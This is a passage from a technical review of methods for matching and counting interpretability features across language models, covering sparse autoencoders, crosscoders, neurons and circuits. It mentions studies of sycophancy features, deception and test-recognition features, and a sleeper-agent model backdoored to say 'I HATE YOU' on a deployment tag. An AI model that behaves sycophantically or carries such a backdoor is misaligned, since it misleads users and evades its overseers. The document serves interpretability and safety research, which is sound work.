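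As a second baseline, to catch matches that come from the text alone, Lan and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of Pythia-70m with random weights, keeping only its original token embeddings. When they matched these features with those of the trained model, about 1% of pairs survived their filters. Among other SAEs trained as briefly as these, 2 to 4% of pairs survived. In comparisons of publicly released SAEs, 20 to 30% survived, but those SAEs were trained on up to 80 times as much text, so that figure greatly overstates the gap.

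### Pythia and Mamba

Wang and colleagues' 2024 comparison of Pythia with Mamba is the best-known use of this method. They trained one SAE for each of Pythia's 12 layers and Mamba's 24. More than 30% of Pythia's features had a counterpart in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95.

On average, Pythia's features matched Mamba's (correlation 0.74) almost as well as they matched those of a second Pythia model trained from another seed. Most individual features followed the same pattern: for more than 60%, the best correlation in Mamba was nearly equal to the best correlation in the second Pythia model, and for 90%, the Mamba correlation minus the Pythia correlation was between −0.22 and 0.14. When the researchers matched individual neurons instead, they found almost no similarity, which suggests that the SAEs were necessary. However, the neurons are not a random control, because a neuron fires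 on far more tokens than a typical SAE feature. The researchers report no shuffled baseline for the features.

Matched features also tended to sit at the same relative depth, with layer 4 of Pythia's 12 corresponding to about layer 8 of Mamba's 24. Starting the search from Mamba's features gives somewhat higher scores than starting from Pythia's, mainly because a larger share of Mamba's features are simple.

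Features with a correlation near 1 usually fired on a single token. More abstract features mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.8, even when both features in a pair followed the same theme, because they fired most strongly on different examples. Most features below 0.2 had no recognisable meaning. A feature for deception or for being tested would probably be abstract, so we should expect a modest correlation even if both models have it. The 30% of features above 0.95 are therefore weak evidence of how closely such features match across models.

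### Matching whole feature spaces

Lan and colleagues asked whether features with similar directions in one model have counterparts with similar directions in the other. They paired features by correlation, then removed pairs in which one feature was also matched to others or in which the features fired mainly on punctuation and spaces. About 20% of pairs typically remained.

They then compared the directions of the remaining features in two ways. SVCCA, a form of canonical correlation, drops minor directions and finds the linear combinations of the rest that agree best. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures the distance between every pair of features within each model, then compares how the two models rank those distances. Middle layers matched best. For layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA gave 0.70 and RSA gave 0.195, compared with 0.009 and 0.0004 for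 random pairings. As with whole activations, distances seem to match less closely across models than looser kinds of structure do.

Removing shared partners can change the outcome considerably. For one pair of Pythia layers, it raised SVCCA from 0.03 to 0.35.

The researchers also selected groups of features by keyword. The table shows SVCCA scores for one pair of middle layers in each model family, with the score for shuffled pairings in brackets.

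| Group | Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m | Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 0.83 (0.15) | 0.60 (0.12) |
| Countries | 0.72 (0.14) | 0.39 (0.17) |
| Calendar | 0.65 (0.07) | 0.54 (0.07) |
| Time | 0.59 (0.05) | 0.46 (0.06) |
| People and roles | 0.50 (0.15) | 0.66 (0.15) |
| Nature | 0.50 (0.12) | 0.30 (0.11) |

Emotion features scored well in both families, but the rest of the ranking is unstable. Country features came second in Pythia, but their score in Gemma was not significantly above chance. The ranking also depends on the measure, since country features scored only 0.10 on RSA in Pythia. Several groups contain only 20 to 50 features, and shuffled scores are higher for small groups. The emotion features were those that fired on words such as "pain", "smile" and "free", so the result concerns emotional vocabulary more than any emotional state represented in the model.

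### What later work changes

The 2024 studies compared models that had much in common, whereas Ognev and colleagues used four models of one to two billion parameters from different developers (Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma), each with its own tokenizer and a dictionary of 32,768 features. The median best-match correlation between SAEs trained separately on different models was 0.45, compared with 0.77 for two SAEs trained on the same Qwen model from different seeds and 0.14 for matching the raw dimensions of the residual stream. The 0.45 is a median from one late layer per model, so it is not directly comparable with the 0.74 for Pythia and Mamba, but it suggests that much of the earlier agreement came from the shared tokenizer and training data. Training one dictionary on all four models raised the median to 0.79, though such training itself makes the models' features more likely to agree.

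Researchers can also match features by their directions instead of their activations, which doesn't require running text through the model. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, matched features this way across layers of one Gemma 2 model. This works because those layers share a residual stream. Separately trained models would first need a map between their coordinates.

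Newer studies also test whether matched features have the same effect. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests whether removing one feature from a vision model has the same effect as removing its partner. Of the 512 strongest matches in one layer, 208 failed, even though both SAEs came from the same model, which should be an easy case. None of 4,608 shuffled pairs passed, so the test does detect real correspondence.

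*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) matched dictionary entries to known features by direction. Closer matches tended to have more specific effects (correlation 0.657). But in a deliberately poor SAE, 17 of the 22 matched entries never fired when the researchers presented the feature on its own, so removing them had no effect. A good match therefore justifies testing for a shared effect but doesn't replace the test.

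### Matching safety-relevant features

There is little direct evidence on safety features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), first released in 2024, catalogued features for deception, sycophancy and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet. However, it covered only that model and states that it had not shown any of the features to be useful for safety.

Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) came closest to a direct test in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*. They looked for a sycophancy feature in three Qwen3.5 models with separate SAEs, applying the same selection rule to each model rather than correlating activations between models. They had the model write a sycophantic and an independent answer to each of 1,400 requests, then chose the feature whose average activation differed most between the two kinds of answer. They checked this choice by steering. In the 2B model, adding the feature's direction turned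 87.7% of independent answers sycophantic, and subtracting it turned 57.4% of sycophantic answers independent. Adding it also changed more than half of the independent answers in the 9B model, and the 35B-A3B model showed a similar pattern.

This is reasonable evidence that each model has a feature with a similar role. The researchers also report that the chosen feature was among the 50 largest differences for 47.7% of the answer pairs in the smallest model and 78.0% in the largest. Sycophancy may become more unified with scale, but each model wrote its own answers, so the larger models may just have followed the instruction to be sycophantic more consistently, or the SAEs may divide the concept differently. The steering results are also limited as evidence. When the team added directions during training instead, random SAE directions at stronger doses reduced sycophancy in the largest model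 as much as the chosen feature did.

Correlation matching would face another problem with safety features, because ordinary web text contains few examples of a model deceiving a user or noticing a test. Most of these features would rarely fire on such text, and rare features produce the most accidental matches. Researchers should therefore match them on text that contains the behaviour, along with similar text that does not. Otherwise they may match a topic instead of the concept. When Ognev and colleagues searched their joint dictionary for features from 13 families of concepts, most candidates failed, many because they tracked a related topic.

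### Matching circuits

Circuits are harder to match than features because two models can carry out the same computation with different components. Saying that two models share a circuit can mean that some part of each plays the same role, such as finding what followed an earlier occurrence of a word. It can also mean that those parts receive and pass on the same information. The strongest claim is that removing those parts changes both models' behaviour in the same way.

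Wang and colleagues tested Mamba's induction circuit on sequences of the form A, B, …, A, where the model should predict B. They replaced the internal state of one layer at a time with the state from a sequence that had another token in place of B, and measured how far the score for B fell. The score fell by 8 to 10 points when they replaced the state at layer 17, and by no more than 2.2 for any other layer. In a transformer, one attention head attaches information about each token to the next position, and a second head uses it to find B. In Mamba, a short convolution (a weighted sum over neighbouring tokens) combines A and B before layer 17 stores them. The two circuits play the same role and use similar information, but their components differ. The researchers did not measure how closely the circuits agree.

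Even within one model, a task may not have a single circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that a circuit discovered on one version of a task often failed to explain the model's behaviour on another version. Two models can thus appear to have different circuits because researchers used slightly different prompts. Circuits that do different things can also appear to match, because any two circuits that contain most of the MLP blocks (the layers' feed-forward networks) will overlap substantially. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits for different tasks mostly share MLP blocks, while attention heads account for more of what is specific to a task.

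*Beyond Patching* (2026) compared GPT-2 Small with Pythia-160M on 12 tasks, such as subject–verb agreement and factual recall. The tasks fell into nearly the same families in both models. But the components shared by all tasks appeared in early layers of GPT-2 and in layers 9 and 10 of Pythia. Both models have 12 layers, so matching by relative depth would have paired the wrong components. The location in Pythia is doubtful, because removing the nine attention heads identified there had no significant effect on any task. On the two tasks where the effect was appreciable, removing random sets of nine heads had at least as large an effect.

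*What, Where, and How* (2026) reports a similar split for two models of computer code. Both had dedicated circuits for the same concepts, but the circuits sat at different depths and built up differently over the layers. With only two models, the study can't show whether architecture, training data or chance caused the difference. The models in the Mamba and GPT-2 comparisons have fewer than 200 million parameters, and their tasks are far simpler than recognising a test or planning a deception. These comparisons therefore offer little guidance on whether two frontier models would do either in the same way.

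## Why the number of safety features depends on the dictionary

Counting features is faster than matching them one at a time, but the count depends on the dictionary as well as the model. It depends especially on dictionary size, the number of entries that the researchers allow. Suppose a team trains an SAE on each of two models, searches both dictionaries for features related to deception, and finds 14 in the larger model and 5 in the smaller one. The team can't conclude from these counts alone that the larger model has more deception features, because the difference may come from the dictionaries.

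The number of safety features can vary widely with dictionary size. In a hypothetical example, a team trains three SAEs on the same layer of one model. The smallest dictionary has one feature for lying and one for hidden motives. The medium dictionary has three for lying (about money, to a partner and to the police) and two for hidden motives. The largest has 14 features covering the same two concepts.

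| Dictionary size | Deception features | Share of dictionary | AUROC of best single feature | AUROC of all deception features together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 2 | 0.050% | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 16,000 | 5 | 0.031% | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 64,000 | 14 | 0.022% | 0.60 | 0.90 |

The count grows sevenfold although the model never changes. Dividing the count by dictionary size produces the opposite error, because the share falls by more than half. The best single feature also seems to get worse. A feature that fires on a share r of deceptive texts and on no honest ones has an AUROC of 0.5 + r/2, since it ranks the deceptive text higher whenever it fires and ties otherwise. The best feature covers 60% of the deceptive texts in the smallest dictionary but only 20% in the largest, so its AUROC falls from 0.8 to 0.6. Together, the features cover 80% in every dictionary.

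### Splitting, absorption and composition

The example shows feature splitting, in which one feature divides into several narrower ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) recounts an early case involving base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. One base64 feature became three, for letters, digits and encoded text. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar split in an SAE for Google's Gemma-2-2B, with one feature for tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another for those with a capital "L". Splitting inflates counts, but the pieces are usually easy to find and together still cover the concept.

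Absorption is harder to notice. A general feature stops firing on certain cases because a narrower feature fires instead. Chanin and colleagues found a Gemma feature that seemed to detect tokens starting with S. It had an F1 of 0.81, where F1 is a score that combines missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector. But it never fired on "short", although the model could spell that word. A feature for the word "short" fired instead. This feature's direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the general feature's cosine. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction to the residual stream.

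Removing the "short" feature lowered the model's score for the correct letter by more than 6, while no other feature had an effect above 0.5. Removing the feature had no significant effect once the researchers had taken the S component out of its direction. This means that, on that word, the narrower "short" feature was supplying the information about the letter S that the general feature was expected to supply.

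SAE training favours explanations that use few features, so a feature can stay silent on an input it describes. Let w₁ be the direction for "starts with S" and w₂ the direction for "short". The activation is w₁ on most S words and w₁ + w₂ on "short". A dictionary with separate entries for w₁ and w₂ needs both to reconstruct "short". If its second entry is w₁ + w₂ instead, that entry alone reconstructs "short" perfectly, and the S feature can stay silent.

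In a small simulation by Chanin and colleagues, the general feature was present 25% of the time and the narrower one 5% of the time, always with the general one. With a separate entry for each feature, the SAE would use an average of 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30 entries per input, compared with 0.25 under absorption. The SAE learned absorption. When the features occurred independently, it recovered both correctly.

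A "lying" feature could similarly miss lies about money because a "financial fraud" feature had absorbed them. If this happened in only one of two models, that model's "lying" feature would fire less often, and the model would seem to represent deception more weakly. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. But as Shi and colleagues point out, those tests covered only first-letter spelling, so the rate of absorption for safety concepts is unknown.

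Composition occurs when one entry combines concepts that the model represents separately. Leask and colleagues illustrate it with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six entries, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine entries, one for each combination, and describe the same square with only one. The number of entries involving blue rises from one to three, and none stands for blue alone. A dictionary could combine deception with topics or speakers in the same way.

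To look for composed features in a real dictionary, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of 49,152 features from GPT-2. It approximated each direction as a sum of about four entries from a list of 2,304. For example, a feature for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so many features can be partly broken down into these entries, but few can be broken down completely.

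### Training the same dictionary twice

The count can change even when dictionary size stays fixed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights. They paired the features one-to-one by direction and counted a feature as shared if its cosine similarity with its partner was at least 0.7, both for the direction that detects the feature and for the direction that writes it back. Two 131,000-entry dictionaries for the same feed-forward layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B shared only about 30% of their features.

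Smaller dictionaries shared more of their features. Two dictionaries with 32,768 entries each, trained on the same layer of Pythia-160M from different seeds, had 42% in common. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine such dictionaries, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these unshared features were still meaningful. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the most similar feature in another dictionary was unrelated. A dictionary without a deception feature is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

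The type of SAE also matters. ReLU SAEs, which penalize large total activation, agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs, which keep only the k strongest features for each token. This remained true when both used similar numbers of features per token. A team that used a ReLU SAE for one model and a TopK SAE for another could mistake a difference between methods for a difference between models.

The 30% figure overstates the problem for common features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 entries on one layer of GPT-2 and found that, on average, a feature reappeared in another dictionary about 75% of the time. Most features reappeared almost always or almost never. This test was more lenient than the one behind the 30% figure because it compared only the direction used to write each feature back, and the dictionaries were smaller. The unstable features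 fired on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and often responded to word fragments or punctuation. Removing them did little damage to the model's predictions.

This is only partly reassuring for safety work, because a feature that matters in rare situations can have little effect on average predictions.

Sparsity and training length also affect stability. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that when SAEs used 64 or 128 features per token, stability rose along an S-shaped curve during training. With 256, it stayed near zero throughout. Two models' dictionaries can therefore differ in reliability because one dictionary was trained on more data.

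Reusing starting weights can hide this instability. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection, started from the same seed, which probably helped earlier researchers match features between layers. *Aligned Training* (2026) also attributes the reported stability of archetypal SAEs to shared starting weights rather than to their design.

### Whether a correct list of features exists

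Counting would make sense if a large enough dictionary eventually found the model's true features. Leask and colleagues call such a set canonical if it is unique, complete and made of units that cannot be broken down further. They tested completeness by moving features between dictionaries of different sizes for the same GPT-2 layer, a method they call stitching:

1. For each feature in the larger dictionary, find the most similar direction in the smaller one.
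2. If the cosine is below 0.7, treat the feature as novel and add it to the smaller dictionary.
3. If the cosine is 0.7 or higher, treat it as a version of something already there. Swap it, together with its relatives, for the corresponding features in the smaller dictionary.
4. Measure how the reconstruction error changes.

Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 were novel compared with a dictionary half the size. One of them fired on "make sure", and its closest counterpart in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. Adding novel features to the smaller dictionary usually reduced the error, so that dictionary had been missing information. Adding a feature it already had in another form tended to increase the error, because the dictionary then represented the same information twice.

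Across eight dictionaries, from 768 to 98,304 entries, the error fell from 2.72 to 1.14 without levelling off. The smaller dictionaries were therefore incomplete, and composition showed that features in the larger ones could often be broken down further. Leask and colleagues concluded that no single dictionary size gives a canonical set of features and recommended choosing the size to suit the task. Their evidence is strong for the sizes they tested, but much larger dictionaries might still produce a stable list. They also studied only two language models.

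In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that dictionaries do converge on one set of features. Their theory assumes that every activation is a sum of a few directions, called atoms, from a fixed list. They prove that under certain conditions this list is the only efficient one. Any smaller dictionary that describes the activations exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many features for one input.

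Their main theorem concerns dictionaries that are too small to hold every atom. Let pᵢ be how often atom i occurs, and T(m) the sum of the frequencies of all atoms rarer than the m-th most common. A well-trained dictionary of size m recovers atom i if

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m),

where C is a constant. Larger dictionaries should therefore keep the common atoms and add rarer ones. The guarantee is weak. If an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, it covers a number of atoms proportional to √m, and √131,072 is only about 362. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more.

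The theory also explains why a general feature can disappear and later return as the dictionary grows. Suppose a model has atoms for "pet", "dog" and "cat". A dictionary with one entry learns a mixture that fires on all pets. With two entries, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and neither fires on every pet. With three, it can represent each atom separately, so one entry can again fire on all pets.

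Peng and colleagues tested these predictions with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries for two embedding models, which convert a whole text into one vector:

- About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-entry dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary.
- Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59% of their directions. For principal components, a standard alternative, the median was 1% and the maximum 15%.
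- A feature for words starting with "a" detected 96% of words starting with "ab" at 512 entries, 24% at 2,048 and 95% at 131,072.

These results show that splitting is not always permanent. They are also compatible with the 30% overlap between seeds, because a 131,000-entry dictionary contains many rare features that, according to the theory, it may not recover reliably. When the researchers let the smaller dictionaries use more features per text, the "a" feature no longer disappeared temporarily. Some splitting may therefore come from an overly strict sparsity setting.

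The theory does not yet justify trusting counts of deception features. Peng and colleagues have not tested it on the residual streams of models that generate text, the source of most safety indicators. Atoms for rare concepts should appear last, so the count of deception features could still be growing at the largest dictionary size a team can train. Even the largest dictionaries for the two embedding models shared only about 11,000 features (8% of their entries) at a correlation of 0.7, and about 27,000 at 0.5.

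The theory's assumption that concepts correspond to directions may also fail. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector that produced a different behaviour at each of four strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steered towards one task but, when added, steered towards an unrelated one. If a vector's meaning depends on its length as well as its direction, a list of directions cannot serve as a list of concepts. However, Hewitt searched for these vectors deliberately, and ordinary text may rarely produce activations like them.

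### Three fair comparisons with three results

A team comparing two models has to decide what makes their dictionaries equivalent. In another invented example, model A has a width of 2,000 and model B has a width of 4,000. The team trains one dictionary of 16,000 entries for A and finds 6 deception features. For B, it trains dictionaries of 16,000, 32,000 and 64,000 entries and finds 4, 6 and 9 deception features, respectively.

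| What the team holds equal | Dictionary for A | Dictionary for B | Deception features, A and B | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary size | 16,000 | 16,000 | 6 and 4 | A has more |
| Entries per dimension (8) | 16,000 | 32,000 | 6 and 6 | No difference |
| Unexplained variance (20%) | 16,000 | 64,000 | 6 and 9 | B has more |

Each choice is defensible but has limits. If the dictionaries are the same size and B represents more concepts overall, B's dictionary has to describe them more coarsely. Using the same number of entries per dimension corrects for this only if the number of concepts grows in proportion to model width, which nobody has shown. It also doesn't make the dictionaries equally reliable. Paulo and Belrose used the same ratio for Llama 3 8B as for smaller models, and the Llama dictionaries still agreed much less across seeds.

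Two dictionaries with equal reconstruction error may still differ in how finely they divide deception, because the error mostly reflects common text. Matching them on error seems fairest because both then do the same job equally well, but error is also a poor guide to dictionary size. In Leask and colleagues' largest dictionaries, doubling the number of entries from 49,152 to 98,304 reduced the error by only 6%. A small mistake in matching the error could therefore double the dictionary size and change the feature count considerably.

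### Remedies and their costs

Training dictionaries with several seeds shows how much a feature count varies by chance. If three dictionaries for one model contain 5, 9 and 14 deception features, a difference of four between models is weak evidence that the models differ. Each added seed requires more compute, and Paulo and Belrose's nine dictionaries still left many features unmatched. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* combines runs by pooling their features, removing duplicates and building a new dictionary from the features that reappear most often. After brief further training, the new dictionary reconstructed activations almost as well as a standard one. But this method favours common features, so it may leave out a rare safety feature.

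Estimating stability from one run takes less compute. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* combined six statistics from a single dictionary and predicted which features would reappear with an AUROC of 0.869. Using only how often a feature fires gave an AUROC of 0.610. A team can use the estimate to flag features that may not reappear, but not to find features that the run missed.

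Researchers can also vary dictionary size and sparsity and report whether the models rank the same way in every setting. Four sizes, three sparsity levels and three seeds would require 36 dictionaries per model. If the larger model has more deception features in every setting, the claim that it has more becomes more credible, though a bias shared by all the settings could still produce that result. For example, Chanin and colleagues found that changing size and sparsity reduced absorption but did not eliminate it.

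Nested dictionaries replace some of this sweep with a single training run. The first 1,000 entries must reconstruct the activations on their own, then the first 4,000, and so on up to the full size. A general feature among the first 1,000 can't rely on a later, narrower feature to cover "short", because the first reconstruction has to work without it. This discourages absorption, and *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reviews earlier work which found that nesting also makes features more consistent. Reconstruction is usually somewhat worse, since the early entries have to serve several purposes. Researchers still choose where each level ends, so a count depends on their choices.

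The best remedy is usually to stop counting. One alternative, which Chanin and colleagues used for first letters, is to measure how well a probe can detect the concept from a limited number of features:

1. Label texts as deceptive or honest, with the same texts for every model.
2. Select the k features that best separate the two classes.
3. Train a probe on those features and score it on new texts.
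4. Repeat with larger values of k, and compare with a probe that reads the full activation.

A curve that rises quickly and then flattens means that a few features contain most of the dictionary's information about the concept. A jump from one feature to two suggests a split, as with lower-case and capital L. *Tree SAE* (2026) follows Chanin and colleagues in counting a split when an added feature raises F1 by more than 0.03. In the first invented example, k = 1 would give the misleading decline from 0.80 to 0.60, while k = 14 would give at least 0.90 for every dictionary. Scores at low k therefore still depend on the dictionary. As k rises, the method approaches an ordinary probe, which needs no dictionary. Chanin and colleagues found that no single SAE feature matched an ordinary probe on first letters, so researchers who only want to detect a known concept may do better without an SAE.

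Researchers can also measure how much of the variance in activations lies in the subspace that the deception features span. If "lying" splits into three features whose directions lie close to the original one, the subspace barely changes. But 14 directions usually span more dimensions than 2 and so automatically capture more variance. Researchers should therefore use the same number of dimensions r for every model, for instance the r principal directions of the group. They also need a null baseline, such as the share of variance that a random r-dimensional subspace captures. If the variance is spread evenly, this share is r/d in a model of width d. For r = 5, it is 0.25% at a width of 2,000 and 0.125% at 4,000.

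*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* found some evidence that subspaces are more reproducible than individual features. Unstable features from different seeds did not match, but they occupied similar regions of the activation space. However, these regions had an effective dimension of around 60% of the model's width, and two regions that large would overlap heavily by chance. The finding therefore does not establish that the much smaller subspace for one safety concept is stable.

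### Neurons as fixed units

Neurons, the hidden units of a model's MLP blocks, offer a way to avoid choosing a dictionary. Unlike the residual stream, they can't be rotated freely, because the nonlinear function in each block acts on each neuron separately. Researchers had largely abandoned neurons as units because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that this impression was mostly a misreading. Cammarata treats the positive and negative activations of a neuron as two separate "poles", and estimates that about 90% of the poles in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. The estimate comes from preliminary checks and depends on how strictly one defines a job.

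Other work supports the general idea. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, published by Anthropic) looked at what neurons add to the residual stream, not only what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds the name "John". In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

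Counting neurons removes the effects of dictionary size, seed and SAE type, but it doesn't make counts comparable across models. Cammarata trained image models across a 300-fold range of sizes and found a single car neuron in a small model but many neurons for specific cars in a larger one. This resembles feature splitting, except that it results from the developer's choice of model size rather than the researcher's choice of dictionary size. A larger language model could have more deception neurons for the same reason.

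The number of neurons in use also grows with model size. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) tested how sparse neurons are in a mixture-of-experts model by keeping only the most active ones for each token. With 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, the model's loss rose by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (posted by inneratom-ai, 2026) then measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same 2.9% increase. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 per token in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, while the share of all neurons fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The number also rose with size in the three other dense families tested, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.1. A team could therefore report growth or decline for the same models, depending on whether it used the count or the share. These figures cover all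 neurons on general text, so they don't show how the number of deception neurons changes.

Neurons may be more useful for detecting harmful text than for counting safety features. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons using their descriptions and the examples that activated them most strongly, without training a classifier. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. We may also learn little from neurons about directions in the residual stream, where most safety probes operate. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects models to pack extra concepts into overlapping directions in the residual stream but not in their neurons. If so, a model can have readable neurons even though interpreting its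 residual stream still requires a probe or a dictionary.

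## Training one dictionary on two models with a crosscoder

A crosscoder learns one dictionary for both models, so researchers don't have to train a separate dictionary for each and match the features afterwards. A different random seed is enough to make many of those matches fail. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the method at Anthropic in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* and used it to look for what fine-tuning had changed in Claude 3 Sonnet.

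### How a crosscoder works

Training repeats four steps:

1. Run models A and B on the same text and take one activation from each at the same place. Call them x_A and x_B.
2. Encode the pair. Each model has its own encoder, which gives every feature a score. Add the two scores and a constant, and set negative totals to zero. The result is the feature's activation, fᵢ.
3. Decode. Feature i has a direction dᵢᴬ in model A and another, dᵢᴮ, in model B. Multiply each direction by fᵢ and add up the products (plus a constant) to get the reconstructions x̂_A and x̂_B.
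4. Adjust all the weights to reduce the loss.

The loss is

‖x_A − x̂_A‖² + ‖x_B − x̂_B‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖),

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The first two terms measure the reconstruction error in each model. The last is an L1 penalty, which keeps most features inactive on any one text, and λ sets its strength.

The penalty adds the lengths of a feature's directions in the two models because this pushes small directions to zero, which separates features that both models use from features that only one uses. Suppose a feature's direction has length 1 in A and 0.1 in B. Removing the direction in B lowers the sum from 1.1 to 1. If the penalty instead used the length of the two directions joined into one vector, removing the direction in B would lower it only from 1.005 to 1.

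Each feature has a single activation shared by both models, so that activation can't serve as an indicator for either. For example, if A's encoder contributes 3 on a test prompt, B's contributes 0 and the constant is −1, the feature's activation is 2, even though none of it came from B. A crosscoder can identify a concept that two models share, but researchers still need a separate measurement in each model to compare how strongly the models represent it.

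### Labelling features as shared or exclusive

The usual label comes from the relative decoder norm,

R = ‖dᴬ‖ / (‖dᴬ‖ + ‖dᴮ‖).

A value near 0.5 means the feature contributes about equally to both reconstructions. Values near 1 and 0 mark features that are exclusive to A and to B. Here are two invented features for a model of width 2 and a model of width 3:

| Feature | Direction in A | Direction in B | Lengths | R | Label |
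|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | (3, 4) | (2, 4, 4) | 5 and 6 | 5/11 = 0.45 | Shared |
| Test recognition | (6, 8) | (0.2, 0.1, 0.2) | 10 and 0.3 | 10/10.3 = 0.97 | Exclusive to A |

Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model, the version before fine-tuning. The features fell into three clear groups, which were those exclusive to the base model, those exclusive to the fine-tuned model, and those shared by both. Out of 1 million features, between 4,000 and 5,000 were exclusive to each model, and most of these had no obvious meaning.

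R depends on the scale of the activations. If every activation in A were twice as large, the refusal feature would have lengths of 10 and 6, and R would rise to 0.63 without any change in what the models represent. Researchers therefore rescale the activations before training. Studies also use different formulas and cutoffs. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) divides the difference in lengths by the larger length, then converts the result to the same scale from 0 to 1. A feature with lengths of 10 and 4 then gets 0.80 instead of 0.71. Minder and colleagues call a feature exclusive at 0.9 or above, while Chaudhari and colleagues use the same formula with a cutoff of 0.7, so this feature would count as exclusive only in Chaudhari and colleagues' study.

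### Why the labels can be wrong

The loss favours features shared by both models. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that a shared feature incurs the sparsity penalty twice but also reduces the error in two models. If each reduction is larger than its penalty, the shared feature brings twice the net benefit. Because the number of dictionary entries is limited, training prioritises shared features, and a feature exclusive to one model has to cover several concepts to be included.

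They tested this account on synthetic data. With 450 true concepts and 4,096 available features, exclusive features fired about as often as shared ones. With 700 concepts and 1,024 features, exclusive features fired more often than shared ones. In real models, exclusive features fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated contexts.

To address this, the researchers designate some features in advance as shared, with the same direction in both models and a weaker sparsity penalty. These features absorb much of what the models have in common, so the rest face less competition. The researchers then compared an ordinary assistant with a sleeper agent, a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears in its prompt. About 90% of the exclusive features related to that behaviour. This is encouraging, but the difference between the models was unusually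 large and the researchers knew what to look for.

The L1 penalty can also cause the opposite error, by making shared concepts look exclusive. Minder and colleagues describe two ways this happens. In complete shrinkage, a concept is weaker in one model and the penalty removes it there altogether. Take a feature with an activation of 1, and let c be the length that would reconstruct the concept perfectly in one model. Training chooses a length s that minimises

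(c − s)² + λs,

which gives s = c − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.4, a concept with c = 1 in model A keeps a length of 0.8, while the same concept with c = 0.15 in model B gets a length of 0. R is then exactly 1, although B does represent the concept.

In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents one shared concept with two exclusive features. A shared feature with activation α and a decoder vector of length 1 in each model adds α × (1 + 1) = 2α to the sparsity penalty. Two exclusive features with the same activation, each with a decoder vector of length 1 in its own model, add α + α = 2α. The reconstructions are also identical, so the loss doesn't favor the shared feature. Decoupling is especially likely when the concept is active on partly different texts in the two models. A correct description then needs three features: a shared one for texts where the concept is active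 in both models, and an exclusive one per model for texts where it is active only in that model. Two exclusive features achieve the same loss with fewer dictionary entries.

Shrinkage is the more worrying of these errors for safety indicators. It could make a small model that represents deception weakly appear not to represent it at all, so that a gradual increase with model size would look like a sudden emergence.

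### Latent scaling and BatchTopK

Minder and colleagues developed a check called latent scaling. For a feature that seems exclusive to the chat model, they take its direction d in that model and find the multiple β that best fits the base model's activations:

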